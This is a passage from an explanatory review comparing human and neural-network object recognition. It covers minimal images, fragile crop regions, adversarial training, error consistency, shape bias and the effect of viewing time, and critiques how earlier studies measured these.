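One adversarially trained network was an exception on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. Its effective robustness was 22.7 points and its relative robustness was 5.7 points, so the defence improved accuracy outright. Adversarial training can evidently help when the style of a picture changes, but a change of style is a very different problem from a crop that moves by one pixel.

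### How people fare on attacked pictures

Adversarial training seems to make a network's mistakes more like human ones. Bartoldson and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Gaziv and colleagues, who found that pictures altered to fool an adversarially trained network are also more likely to fool people. Pictures altered to fool ordinary networks can fool people too, but only when people have limited time to look. This suggests that adversarially trained networks rely more on features that people can see and find meaningful.

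Bartoldson and colleagues found further evidence in tests on CIFAR-10 that even the best defence noticeably lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures. Their best network classified 93.68% of these pictures correctly, while ordinary networks score close to 100%. After AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, their network classified 73.71% correctly. This was a record in 2024, up from about 71%.

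Much of the progress came from a form of data augmentation. Bartoldson and colleagues trained the network on seven computer-generated pictures for every real one. Another network, trained only on generated pictures, reached 71.7% accuracy under attack, which also beat the previous record. Unlike ordinary crops, which only reuse existing pictures, generated pictures add new examples, so they could in principle also help with fragile regions. But an image generator trained on CIFAR-10 would probably reproduce the dataset's usual compositions, including the typical sizes and positions of objects.

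The attack fooled the record-setting network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. Three members of the research team classified these altered pictures, then the originals, and their accuracy was 25% lower on the altered versions. GPT-4, an older vision-language model, classified 44% of the altered pictures correctly.

Assuming people would have classified the other 7,371 pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. This implies that they recognised about 64% of the pictures that had fooled the network.

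Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the altered pictures invalid because too few of the people and GPT-4 had recognised the labelled object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. One altered picture of a horse no longer looked like a horse to them. Without the invalid pictures, the network's accuracy was 79.49% and estimated human accuracy was 96.46%, so a gap of 17 points remained.

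The human figures come from only three people, all involved in the research. They are also upper estimates, because they assume people would make no mistakes on the pictures the network got right. The algorithm designed the alterations to fool the network, so the figures do not show how people would do against alterations designed to fool people.

Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that even with unlimited training pictures, their methods would need about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to reach human level on this test. That would take 25,000 of 2024's leading graphics processors about 3,000 years. More efficient training methods or better network designs could lower the estimate. But a network that reached human level on pixel attacks could still have many fragile regions.

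## How large is the gap to human recognition on fragile regions?

No single figure gives the size of the gap. Networks almost certainly fail more often than people when a large, clear crop moves or shrinks slightly, and the two rely on different parts of the picture. But the two numerical comparisons from 2019 treated people and networks differently, which could account for much of the gap they found.

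### People's success on network-selected regions

Srivastava and colleagues first tested people on 40 pairs of ImageNet regions, drawn at random from those that were fragile under shrinking. In each pair, a network had classified a region correctly and a slightly smaller version of it incorrectly. Separate groups of 20 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk labelled the two versions, so nobody could recognise the smaller one from having seen the larger one. They chose among the ten broad categories used in the main count, such as dogs, boats and furniture.

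On average, people's success rates on the two versions differed by 14.5%, while the network's confidence differed by 56%. If both figures are percentage points, the human difference was about a quarter of the network's.

The network's confidence in the true label fell by 56 points on average, so these flips were not near-ties. Under top-5 scoring, the true label must have ranked sixth or lower in the smaller region, so its probability there was at most one in six, or about 17%. Its average probability in the larger region must therefore have been between 56% and 73%.

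The network's gap is inflated, though, because the test included only pairs whose smaller version the network got wrong, while people's answers played no part in the selection. A second network might have had a much smaller gap on the same 40 pairs, but Srivastava and colleagues don't report results for one.

They also compared two different quantities, the share of 20 people who chose the right label and one network's confidence. If they had scored the network's answers as right or wrong, its gap would have been 100 points on every pair by construction. The closest equivalent to the human figure would be the share of 20 separately trained networks that chose the right label.

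The task was also easier for people. A participant who could see only some fur could choose "dog", while the network had to include the correct breed in its five best guesses from 1,000 labels. Broad labels make people more likely to recognise both versions, which would lower the human gap. Guessing would also lower it, but by less. Someone who recognises nothing and guesses from ten options is right 10% of the time, so a true 16-point fall in recognition would appear as a fall of about 14.5 points.

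It is also unclear how much of the 14.5 points is due to chance. With only 20 people per version, two groups shown the same picture would differ in success rate by roughly 8 to 13 points on average, ignoring which is higher, if the true rate is between 50% and 90%. Srivastava and colleagues do not say whether they ignored the direction of the difference. If they did, most of the 14.5 points could be noise. If they instead let rises offset falls in the average, chance would mostly cancel out over 40 pairs, and people really did find the smaller versions harder.

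### Minimal images in the same photographs

The second comparison used six pictures from the 2016 human experiment. For regions of the same relative size, Srivastava and colleagues counted an average of 5.3 minimal images per picture for people and 13.4 for networks, about 2.5 times as many. For networks, they counted regions that were strictly fragile under shrinking as minimal images. In the published examples, these regions had P = 40%, and the human minimal images had P between 35% and 45%.

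The figure of 13.4 cannot be a simple average over six pictures, because 80 regions in total would give 13.3 and 81 would give 13.5. It may also be averaged over several networks, but Srivastava and colleagues do not explain it.

A bigger problem is that the two searches differed. The 2016 researchers followed a tree of corner crops, which reached only a few positions at each size. The network search covered every position, one pixel apart, so it could count almost the same region several times. A correctly classified region is strictly fragile only if nine smaller squares within it all fail, and two regions one pixel apart share six of those nine squares.

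Fonaryov and Lindenbaum measured the effect of such near-duplicates in their own experiment on a network. They found 51.5 minimal patches per picture, but only 20.6 when they excluded patches a single pixel away from another. Excluding them reduced the count by a factor of 2.5, as large as the whole difference between networks and people in the 2019 comparison. The pictures and networks were different, so the factor does not apply exactly to that comparison, but it shows that the search method could change the count this much.

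The direction of the change may also matter. A human minimal image always changes from recognised to unrecognised, but a strictly fragile region can change in either direction. The two directions were about equally common in the ImageNet count, so if the 13.4 includes both, only about 6.7 are equivalent to human minimal images.

The difference in reduction size, however, could make the comparison understate the gap. In the human experiment, each crop had about 80% of the side length of the previous one, which removes 36% of the area. Taking two pixels off the side of a 100-pixel region removes only 4%. People would probably have far fewer minimal images at a given size if every two-pixel reduction had to make recognition fail. Matching the procedures could narrow the gap in some respects and widen it in others.

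Counts per picture also depend on resolution, because a full search covers more positions in a larger photograph. The number of positions covered by a tree search does not grow in this way, so the ratio of 2.5 would change with picture size.

### Do they occur in the same places?

Srivastava and colleagues compared locations using the intersection over union of the two maps, which is the number of positions marked in both divided by the number marked in either. This ratio was below 6% for every picture.

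The 6% overlap is less extreme than it sounds because the highest possible value was well below 100%. If each minimal image marks one position, the overlap would be only 40% even if all 5.3 human positions were among the network's 13.4. Two minimal images one pixel apart would also count as a complete mismatch. To interpret the 6%, researchers would need to know how much the maps overlap between two networks or between two groups of people.

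Networks and people evidently rely on different fragments of an image, whatever the exact overlap. The human minimal images of an eagle centre on its head and wing, while the network's fragile regions consist mostly of background. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum also found that people usually could not recognise their network's minimal patches.

### The gap after data augmentation and regularisation

Srivastava and colleagues studied data augmentation and regularisation in CIFAR-10 networks. They concluded that these remedies left the networks with far more fragile regions than people have, reasoning that people can hardly tell the two versions of a region apart. As evidence, they cited the two human tests, which used other pictures and other networks.

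The 14.5-point and 56-point figures describe a gap that existed even though the ImageNet networks were trained with the standard remedies. They do not show how much of the gap those remedies had closed, because there is no network trained without them for comparison.

The human level is particularly unclear at 12 pixels, the region size where the remedies helped most. A region of that size in a CIFAR-10 picture has P = 37.5%, within the range where people had minimal images in the six shared pictures. Srivastava and colleagues give 10 by 10 pixels as an example size for a human minimal image. People might well have a substantial number of fragile regions at 12 pixels, so the remaining gap there could be much smaller than at larger sizes.

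### Running the human procedure on a network

The 2016 experiment compared people with computer models only on crops that people's failures had selected. In 2021, Funke and colleagues reversed this by letting a network select its own crops. They used BagNet-33, a version of ResNet-50 that bases its answer on separate pieces of 33 by 33 pixels, because it can process very small pictures without enlargement. Their search worked as follows:

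1. Pass the picture to the network, and continue only if its probability for the correct label is at least 50%.
2. Make smaller versions by cropping towards each corner or reducing the resolution.
3. Keep the version with the highest probability for the correct label.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every smaller version falls below 50%. The last version above 50% is the minimal image.
5. Subtract the probability for its best smaller version from the probability for the minimal image.

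The network's average recognition gap was 0.99 on the pictures from the human experiment, compared with 0.71 for people, and it was also large on ImageNet pictures. For a picture of glasses, the network's probability fell from 0.9999 to 0.0002 in one step. Funke and colleagues concluded that the network was as sensitive as people to small losses of information, and that only the precise features differed.

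They also criticised the 2016 claim that models lack features "critical for recognition". By the same logic, people's poor results on network-selected crops would mean that people lack critical features too, a conclusion that is plainly too strong.

The figure of 0.99 has its own weaknesses. It is an average over only three pictures. According to an appendix to the paper by Funke and colleagues, one of the ten original pictures, an eye, had no suitable ImageNet label, and the network recognised only three of the other nine well enough to start the search. About 60% of the 1,000 ImageNet pictures passed the same test. The search also kept only the best crop at each step, whereas the human experiment followed every recognisable one.

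Funke and colleagues learned from the 2016 researchers that the human figure of 0.71 covers only minimal images that more than 65% of people recognised, paired with reduced versions that fewer than 20% recognised, so the gap had to be larger than 0.45. Across all the human minimal images, the average drop was 0.57, even when measured against the least recognised reduced version of each. The network's drop was measured against the best recognised reduced version, which makes it smaller, yet by these numbers it was still larger than people's.

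Part of this extra sharpness comes from comparing one network with a group of people. Suppose each person recognises an object down to some size and then fails completely. If people's limits are spread evenly over four steps in size, the group's success rate falls by 25 points at each step, even though each person fails abruptly. A single network has only one limit, so its drop isn't averaged out in this way. Funke and colleagues also note that classifiers tend to be overconfident, giving almost all the probability to one label, so a change of answer can move the original label's probability from nearly one to nearly zero.

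When Funke and colleagues allowed every crop position instead of just the corners, they found smaller minimal images but similar recognition gaps. A sharp drop in recognition does not distinguish people from networks. Any observer that recognises a whole picture but not a tiny fragment must have a minimal image somewhere in between, and both people and networks fail abruptly there.

### Other searches for networks' minimal images

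Fonaryov and Lindenbaum reached a similar result with a different method. They trained 16 networks on greyscale 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories, one network for each patch size from 32 pixels down to 2. A patch was minimal if the network's confidence in the correct label was above 0.5 for that patch but below 0.5 for all nine patches inside it that were two pixels smaller. On average, confidence fell by 0.64 between a minimal patch and the best of its nine smaller patches.

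They also tested the human minimal images of an aeroplane and a bird, the two pictures from 2016 that fitted their categories. The average drop was only 0.11. They explain that choosing among ten categories is much easier than naming an object without a list of options. A patch that is barely enough for a person contains more than their network needed, so the network could still classify the smaller version.

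A different explanation is that the 2016 models already did poorly on the minimal images. A small drop in confidence is consistent with both explanations, because confidence changes little if it is high for both patches or low for both. Fonaryov and Lindenbaum report the size of the drop but not the confidence before it, so we cannot use their test to distinguish between the two.

The size of a network's minimal images also depends on its design. Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023), in *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, compared networks whose receptive fields ranged from 11 to 227 pixels across. The receptive field is the area of the picture that can affect one unit in the last convolutional layer. They repeatedly cropped each correctly classified picture towards its four corners, keeping 75% of the height and width each time, until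 the network failed on all four crops. Four rounds of cropping leave about 10% of the original area.

Networks with larger receptive fields recognised smaller crops. In one picture of a zebra, the network with the largest field needed only the face or some stripes, while the network with the smallest field needed much more of the picture. The difference between networks was greatest for sketches, which have no texture, and smallest for animal photographs.

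Farahat and colleagues then added layers that could combine features from distant parts of the picture. This reduced the difference between the networks, but not when they scrambled the features' positions before the new layers. The networks had evidently learned to use the arrangement of an object's parts.

These results make it harder to describe machine recognition with a single level. BagNet-33 has a deliberately small receptive field, so its minimal images are probably larger than those of an ordinary ResNet. Farahat and colleagues did not test people on the crops.

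### Action videos and the matched threshold

The most recent comparison with people is the March 2026 study of kitchen videos, in which Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues returned to human-selected crops. They tried to make the measurement fairer by adjusting for the difficulty of each action. For "put", the calculation was:

1. Find the average share of people who recognised the minimal crops, which was 59%.
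2. Choose a threshold so that the model's confidence is above it for 59% of the same crops. The threshold came to about 0.15.
3. For the crops at or above the threshold, calculate the average fall in the model's confidence when the crop is reduced further.

For "put", people's recognition fell by 35.5 percentage points, while the model's confidence rose slightly, by an average of 1.05 points (a gap of −1.05). Over all the spatial reductions, the mean gap was 0.373 for people and −0.037 for the model.

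The threshold matches the share of crops but not the level of confidence. A model whose confidence is 0.15 can lose at most 15 points, while a recognition rate of 59% can fall by 59. For "serve", the model's gap was 0.00 points with a standard deviation of 0.01, which suggests that it gave the correct verb almost no confidence at either size. The share of reduced crops that stay above the threshold would be a closer match to the recognition rate, which is also a share.

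The spatial comparison has the selection problem that Funke and colleagues identified. The researchers chose each minimal crop because each of its smaller versions was recognised by fewer than half of the participants, so the selection guaranteed a drop in human recognition.

Another part of the study avoids some of this problem. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues cut each minimal video into five blocks, changed their order and included the result whether or not people still recognised it. People's recognition fell by 0.247 on average, while the model's mean gap was −0.038. However, the researchers had selected the starting crops for containing barely enough information for people, which makes people more vulnerable to any further loss.

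The study also shows the model relying on surrounding objects in one "put" video. The model got the action wrong when a crop kept most of the hand and the object it held but removed 96% of the visible area of the surrounding objects. It got the action right on another crop that kept 79% of the surroundings but only 3% of the object and 0.6% of the hand. This fits the earlier finding that networks' fragile regions sometimes lie in the background, but the evidence comes from one model and 36 videos, all filmed in kitchens.

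### What remains of the difference

Putting the studies side by side shows how much depends on who selects the regions.

| Regions selected by | Study | Average drop for people | Average drop for networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Ullman and colleagues | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| People | Fonaryov and Lindenbaum | Not tested | 0.11 |
| People | Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues, spatial crops | 0.37 | −0.04 |
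| Networks | Srivastava and colleagues | 0.145 | 0.56 |
| Networks | Fonaryov and Lindenbaum | Not tested | 0.64 |
| Networks | Funke and colleagues | Not tested | 0.99 |

Some of the drops are in success rates and others are in confidence scores, so they are not all on the same scale. Even so, in every study that tested both people and networks, the drop was larger for the group whose failures were used to select the regions. None of the studies gives an unbiased estimate of how often people's or networks' answers change.

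The difference in large regions is the least affected by this criticism. Human minimal images appear only when little of the object is visible, while 1% or 2% of ResNet's regions at P = 80% were loosely fragile. Nobody seems to have shown people pairs of large neighbouring regions chosen at random, but the video study provides related evidence. Its first round of cropping affected people less than the model, and human recognition began to fall steeply only in the second round.

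The difference in content is also well supported, because models did badly on people's minimal images and people could rarely recognise a network's. Funke and colleagues accept this difference too.

Networks probably have more large fragile regions than people, for whom the rate is presumably close to zero. For small regions, the ratio of 13.4 to 5.3 depends too much on the search method to show which has more. The evidence is also limited because the human searches stopped when recognition failed, so they could not find regions that become recognisable after a further reduction. In the video study, the model went from wrong to right 257 times and from right to wrong 866 times. Rahmaniboldaji and colleagues say that people rarely recovered from a wrong answer in a pilot test, but they did not measure this in the main experiment.

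### Explanations from Ullman's group

Ullman's group does not seem to have published a direct reply to Funke and colleagues. The Weizmann Institute still states on its *Minimal Recognizable Configurations (MIRCs) Project* page that people use features and processes that current models do not, a claim based on the human-selected images. But Guy Ben-Yosef, who worked with Ullman on minimal images, was one of the three researchers behind the 2019 study, which showed that networks have sharp drops of their own.

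The group's other work gives different reasons to think that people process these images in a special way. One comes from *Structured learning and detailed interpretation of minimal object images* (2017), which reports that people who recognise a minimal image can also identify the parts inside it, and concludes that recognition and interpretation go together. The Weizmann Institute page proposes that the brain first activates a few possible categories and then checks for the parts and relations that each should have. An ordinary classifier returns only a label, so a sharp drop in its confidence is not evidence that it has identified any parts. The later criticism by Funke and colleagues largely leaves this argument intact.

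Gruber, Ullman and Ahissar (2021) offer another explanation in *Oculo-retinal dynamics can explain the perception of minimal recognizable configurations*, connecting recognition of these images to eye movements and the retina's response. In the Weizmann Institute's *Seeing Things Differently*, Ahissar adds that a person's perception of an object changes from one look to the next.

If so, a person with unlimited viewing time effectively receives many slightly different versions of a picture, while a classifier usually receives one. Some of people's stability could come from combining these views. The comparison would be fairer if the network classified several neighbouring crops and took the most common answer, or if people saw the picture only briefly.

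### Designing a fair test

Funke and colleagues recommend making the conditions, instructions and procedures as similar as possible for people and machines. Some recent tests come close. *GestaltBench* (2026), for example, gave three vision-language models the same 60 items, questions and scoring as its human participants. For fragile regions, a fair test would need at least the following:

- **Neutral selection.** Researchers would choose pairs of neighbouring regions at random, without first checking who fails on them.
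- **The same changes.** People and networks would receive the same one-pixel shifts and two-pixel shrinks, at both small and large region sizes.
- **The same labels.** If people choose among ten categories, researchers would add up the network's probabilities within each category and take the highest total as its answer.
- **Groups on both sides.** The test would compare many people with many separately trained networks.
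- **A baseline for chance.** Two groups would classify the same region, to show how much results differ when nothing has changed.

Such an experiment could use far fewer people than the 2016 experiment, which had about 14,000. With two random pairs from each of 500 photographs and 20 people per region, it would need 40,000 judgements. If each participant judged one region from each of 100 photographs, 400 people would be enough.

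The analysis would have to separate real changes from chance. If n observers classify each region, and the shares who get the two regions right are p₁ and p₂, a suitable measure for each pair is

(p₁ − p₂)² − [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (n − 1)

The first term is the squared difference between the groups. The second subtracts the part expected by chance, so the average over many pairs should be zero if the small change has no effect on the group's success. The formula works for both people and networks, provided that different observers classify the two regions.

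Comparing a group's success rates on two regions would measure only the fragility that observers share. If five networks recognise only the first region and five others recognise only the second, the group's success rate is the same for both, although the change of region affected all ten networks. To detect such individual changes in people, researchers would have to show the same person both regions, perhaps weeks apart so that the person remembers less of the first. They would also have to show some people the same region twice, because people sometimes change their answers to an unchanged picture.

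To find out how much the remedies help, researchers could run the test on CIFAR-10 with people and with versions of the small AlexNet trained with and without data augmentation and regularisation. The share of the gap that the remedies close would be

(rate without remedies − rate with remedies) / (rate without remedies − human rate)

The size of the remaining gap depends heavily on the missing human rate. For example, remedies that cut fragile regions from 40% to 30% would close a third of the gap if the human rate were 10%, and all of it if the human rate were 30%.

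## How close do networks come to people on other recognition tests?

The best networks now match or beat people on many kinds of distorted picture, but networks and people still tend to get different pictures wrong. Large training sets have done more to close the gap than training on any particular distortion. The result also depends on how long people may look, and in several of the tests where networks did better, people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

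### Training on one kind of distortion

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared people with three ImageNet networks on twelve kinds of change to a picture, including blur, noise, low contrast and rotation. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern, and chose among 16 categories such as dog, car and chair. The researchers added up each network's probabilities within the same 16 categories. People did about as well as the networks when only the colours changed and better on everything else, sometimes by a small margin.

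The researchers then trained a ResNet-50 from scratch, using one or more of the distortions as data augmentation. The table shows accuracy on clear pictures and on pictures with two kinds of noise. Uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel, and salt-and-pepper noise turns some pixels black or white. Guessing would give about 6% accuracy.

| Training pictures | Clear colour pictures | Uniform noise | Salt-and-pepper noise |
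|---|---|---|---|
| Clear colour only | 96.7% | 6.2% | 6.1% |
| Uniform noise only | 8.1% | 80.3% | 6.2% |
| Salt-and-pepper noise only | 10.4% | 10.2% | 79.4% |
| Eight kinds, without uniform noise | 95.5% | 11.0% | 78.6% |
| Eight kinds, without salt-and-pepper noise | 95.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% |
| People, for comparison | 88.5% | 45.6% | Not tested |

The network trained on uniform noise beat people by 35 points on that noise but did no better than chance on salt-and-pepper noise, although the two look much alike to a person. Even training on eight kinds of picture barely improved accuracy on a kind left out of training. This matches Azulay and Weiss's results for crops and shrunken pictures.

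Some augmentations do improve accuracy on distortions that were not used in training. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, found that training with random crops, colour changes and blur made networks more accurate on pictures with uniform noise. These networks had learned without labels, but networks trained with labels and the same alterations did just as well, so the benefit came from the augmentation.

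### Larger training sets

The 2021 comparison covered 52 networks and 90 people, who gave 85,120 answers on 17 sets of altered pictures. People again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. The best networks were more accurate than people on 12 of the sets, including those with rotated, noisy and low-contrast pictures. Noisy Student, a network trained on 300 million pictures, beat people by a large margin on average.

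A larger training set helped the most, and the network's design mattered less. The more strongly a network had been adversarially trained against pixel attacks, the worse it did on randomly degraded pictures. Turning the picture by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50%.

People were still more robust on the other five sets: sketches, silhouettes, edge drawings, blurred pictures, and pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another. Networks trained on large datasets came closer to people on these sets too.

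### Measuring whether the same pictures cause errors

Two observers can be equally accurate and fail on different pictures. Error consistency, which Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020) proposed in *Beyond accuracy*, measures how far their errors fall on the same ones:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the share of pictures that both observers get right or both get wrong. The agreement expected by chance is c_exp = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies.

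Suppose a person and a network each classify 100 pictures and get 80 right. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the pictures. If ten of their 20 errors fall on the same pictures, both are right on 70 and both are wrong on ten, so they agree on 80%. Error consistency is then (0.80 − 0.68) / 0.32 = 0.375. It would be 0 if only four errors coincided and 1 if all 20 did.

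The correction for chance is essential when accuracy is high. Two observers who are each right on 95% of pictures must agree on at least 90% of them, even if they never get the same picture wrong.

When the two accuracies are equal, κ is the same quantity as the correlation r in the earlier calculations, except that it relates two observers' results on one picture instead of one network's results on two neighbouring regions. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) proved in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that κ is then also the share of answers one observer would have to copy from the other to produce the same agreement, if the remaining answers were independent.

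On the 12 sets where networks were more accurate than people, Geirhos and colleagues found that networks' errors were much less consistent with people's errors than different people's errors were with each other. More robust networks were no more consistent with people. On the five sets where people were more accurate, networks' consistency with people rose with their accuracy. Networks of very different designs mostly failed on the same pictures as one another.

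CLIP, trained on 400 million pictures with captions, made the most human-like errors overall. Noisy Student was trained on almost as many pictures and was very accurate, but its errors were not especially human-like, so the number of pictures cannot alone explain CLIP's result.

### How firm is the consistency gap?

Part of the gap on those 12 sets may come from the networks' higher accuracy. Klein and colleagues point out that error consistency cannot be high when two accuracies are far apart. For example, if a person gets 75% of pictures right and a network gets 95%, κ can be at most 0.27, even if the person also fails on every picture the network gets wrong. People tend to have similar accuracies, so κ between two people can be higher.

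The measure is also noisy. Klein and colleagues calculated that even with 400 pictures, a 95% confidence interval is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between people and networks in the 2021 comparison. They recalculated those results with confidence intervals and concluded that the gap between people and networks is probably real, but many of the reported differences between networks could be due to chance.

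Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, reanalysed the same human answers after sorting the distortions by how much they lowered human accuracy. They left out the most extreme ones, on which people were only guessing. Under mild distortions, the errors of convolutional networks were more like human errors than those of vision transformers were, but under severe distortions the order reversed. Models trained on pictures and text, such as CLIP, ranked high in both cases. No model agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

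Error consistency ignores which wrong answer an observer gives, so Xu and colleagues also measured how often two observers chose the same wrong label when both were wrong. Under mild distortions, several models came close to the human level on this measure. Some distortions evidently make an object look like a specific different object to both people and networks.

### Recent models on silhouettes

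Some commercial models have since reached the human level of consistency on one of the five sets where people used to be ahead. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models on 80 of the black silhouettes and compared their answers with existing answers from ten people. The average consistency between two people was 0.49.

| Observer | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
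|---|---|---|
| People | 71.9% | 0.49 |
| ResNet-50 | 73.8% | 0.32 |
| CLIP | 75.0% | 0.45 |
| DINOv2 | 80.0% | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.2% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.5% | 0.59 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.7% | 0.39 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5% | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82.3% | 0.44 |

34 models were more accurate than people, but only four were as consistent with people as people were with each other: GPT-5.5, two versions of GPT-5.4, and Claude Opus 4.6. Unequal accuracy does not explain the others' low consistency, because a network that gets 80% right could still have a consistency of up to 0.78 with a person who gets 72% right.

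Newer models were not reliably more human-like. Claude Opus 4.8 scored well below Claude Opus 4.6, although some of that difference could be chance, because the test used only 80 pictures. ResNet-50 had help that the commercial models did not, because Athreya and Malladi read its answers by comparing each silhouette with typical examples built from other silhouettes. The commercial models answered a written question, but some of them may have been trained on the pictures and human answers, which had been public for years.

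Results are similar when models describe whole scenes. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that recent models make fewer errors of every kind than older ones, but still sometimes rely on different parts of an image than people do. Networks' fragile regions differ from people's minimal images in the same way.

### Fragmented objects

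Most networks do badly when only pieces of an object's outline remain. In *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision*, Lonnqvist, Scialom and colleagues (2025) replaced the outlines of everyday objects with separate dots or short line segments, then removed up to 88% of the pieces. Fifty people chose among 12 categories after seeing each picture for 200 milliseconds. They saw the most fragmented pictures first, so they could not rely on memory of a fuller version.

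People still got about half the pictures right when 35% of the pieces remained. The researchers tested 1,038 networks, using 120 other fragmented pictures to train a simple classifier on each network's output. According to their fitted curves, the average network did no worse than people with the fewest pieces (25% against about 21%), but with all the pieces its accuracy rose only to 44%, while people's rose to 83%.

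A network's accuracy correlated more strongly with the size of its training set (0.81) than with the amount of computation it used per picture (0.33). Only networks trained on about 5 billion pictures approached the human level. GPT-4o, which answered without the extra training, also came close.

Both people and networks did better with line segments than with dots, presumably because segments show which way the outline runs. This advantage was larger in networks trained on more pictures. Lonnqvist and colleagues therefore suggest that networks can learn from data to join up outlines, without a special design.

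Training a small ResNet on a mixture of ordinary and fragmented ImageNet pictures also made it better at recognising fragments and more reliant on shape, but its accuracy on full-colour pictures fell slightly.

### Training that imitates infant vision

A baby's vision is blurred, low in contrast and weak in colour, and it improves over years. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, turned this into a form of data augmentation that changes as training goes on. In one version, each pass through the training pictures represents two months of life, from birth to the age of 25. The software makes three changes to each picture:

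- It blurs the picture to match typical eyesight at that age. For 20/600 vision, the blur in a 224-pixel picture has a standard deviation of about nine pixels.
- It splits the picture into waves of different frequencies and deletes those too faint for that age.
- It mixes the colour picture with a grey copy, using the formula I = (1 − S) × grey + S × colour, where S rises from 0 to 1 as colour vision matures.

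The main test used pictures with the shape of one object and the texture of another, such as an aeroplane with elephant skin. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture. It is about 0.96 for adults and 0.90 for four-year-olds. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way on 1.5 million pictures had a shape bias of 0.34 and an accuracy of 63.0% on normal pictures.

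The infant-vision schedule raised shape bias to 0.90 with the settings that most favoured shape. A balanced version reached 0.83 but lost 4.3 percentage points of accuracy. The version tuned for accuracy reached 0.70 with 65.0% accuracy, slightly above that of the ordinary network. Much of the increase in shape bias therefore came without any loss of accuracy, but getting close to the human level reduced accuracy.

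Lu and colleagues also tested the balanced network and 20 people on increasingly blurred images of objects and faces, and the network's accuracy fell roughly as fast as theirs. Since its training included blur, this could be another case of a network handling a familiar distortion. The network was about twice as accurate as the ordinary one under strong noise, rain and snow, none of which were in the training schedule, but no people took those tests.

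The network relied less on shape when the researchers shuffled the ages at random than when the ages came in order. Contrast had the largest effect of the three changes. On its own it gave a shape bias of 0.73, compared with 0.41 for blur alone.

A network that relies on an object's whole shape might be less sensitive to losing one column of pixels, but Lu and colleagues did not report a test of small shifts. They found that networks trained on pictures with altered textures had a high shape bias but were poor at finding abstract shapes hidden in scenes, so a high shape bias alone does not show that a network handles shape as people do.

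### Unusual poses

Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, measured the effect of viewing time. They used three-dimensional models to make pictures of 51 objects, both upright and rotated, and asked 24 people to choose between two labels for each picture. Half saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and half for 150, and a flickering pattern followed each picture. Everyone then repeated the test with no time limit and took two seconds per picture on average.

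| Observer | Upright | Unusual pose |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Five vision networks, average | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 84.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100% | 97.7% |

Guessing between two options gives 50% accuracy, so the table understates the differences. If people guess whenever they fail to recognise an object, an accuracy of 69.8% means they recognised about 40% of the rotated objects. By the same calculation, the five networks recognised 34%, and people with unlimited time recognised 98%.

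The choice of pictures was partly biased against networks. Ollikka and colleagues selected the poses using another network, EfficientNet, which had misclassified nearly half of them. The wrong labels also came from EfficientNet's mistakes. But even on the poses that EfficientNet had classified correctly, the five networks averaged 80.0%, while people with unlimited time were almost perfect.

Even when accuracy was similar, the five networks' errors were more consistent with one another than with those of people who had 40 milliseconds to view each image. All the networks misclassified a stretcher as a matchstick, perhaps because of its thin legs, while most people identified it correctly. Jellyfish were easier for the networks than for people. The networks may have used fine markings that people could not make out in so short a time.

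Gemini 1.5 Flash performed about as well as people with unlimited time, so even in 2024 not all large models had this weakness. Ollikka and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was how the model processes pictures or what its training data contained.

### How much does viewing time explain?

Viewing time explains a good part of the difference on unusual poses. People's accuracy rose by almost 19 points when viewing time increased from 40 to 150 milliseconds, and by more than ten further points when it was unlimited. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain uses the extra time to gather more evidence, to pass signals back and forth between visual areas, or to move the eyes across the object. Eye movements probably don't explain the improvement between 40 and 150 milliseconds, because there is too little time to make them.

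The networks' lead on distorted pictures is less decisive because people saw each picture for only 200 milliseconds. Geirhos and colleagues set this limit to make the comparison fairer to networks that process a picture in a single pass, and they note that people might do better with more time.

People had the same 200 milliseconds to view fragmented objects and still beat nearly all the networks, so viewing time does not explain those results. Even with unlimited time, people do not always do better than networks. Malik, Crowder and Mingolla (2022), in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently*, asked 32 people to name objects in scrambled pictures at their own pace, choosing from ten categories. When every pixel was moved to a random place, people, who had no comparable training, could only guess, but a ResNet-50 trained on such pictures got 47% right on the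 full test set. Only the mix of colours survives this kind of scrambling, so the network must have learned which colours go with which objects.

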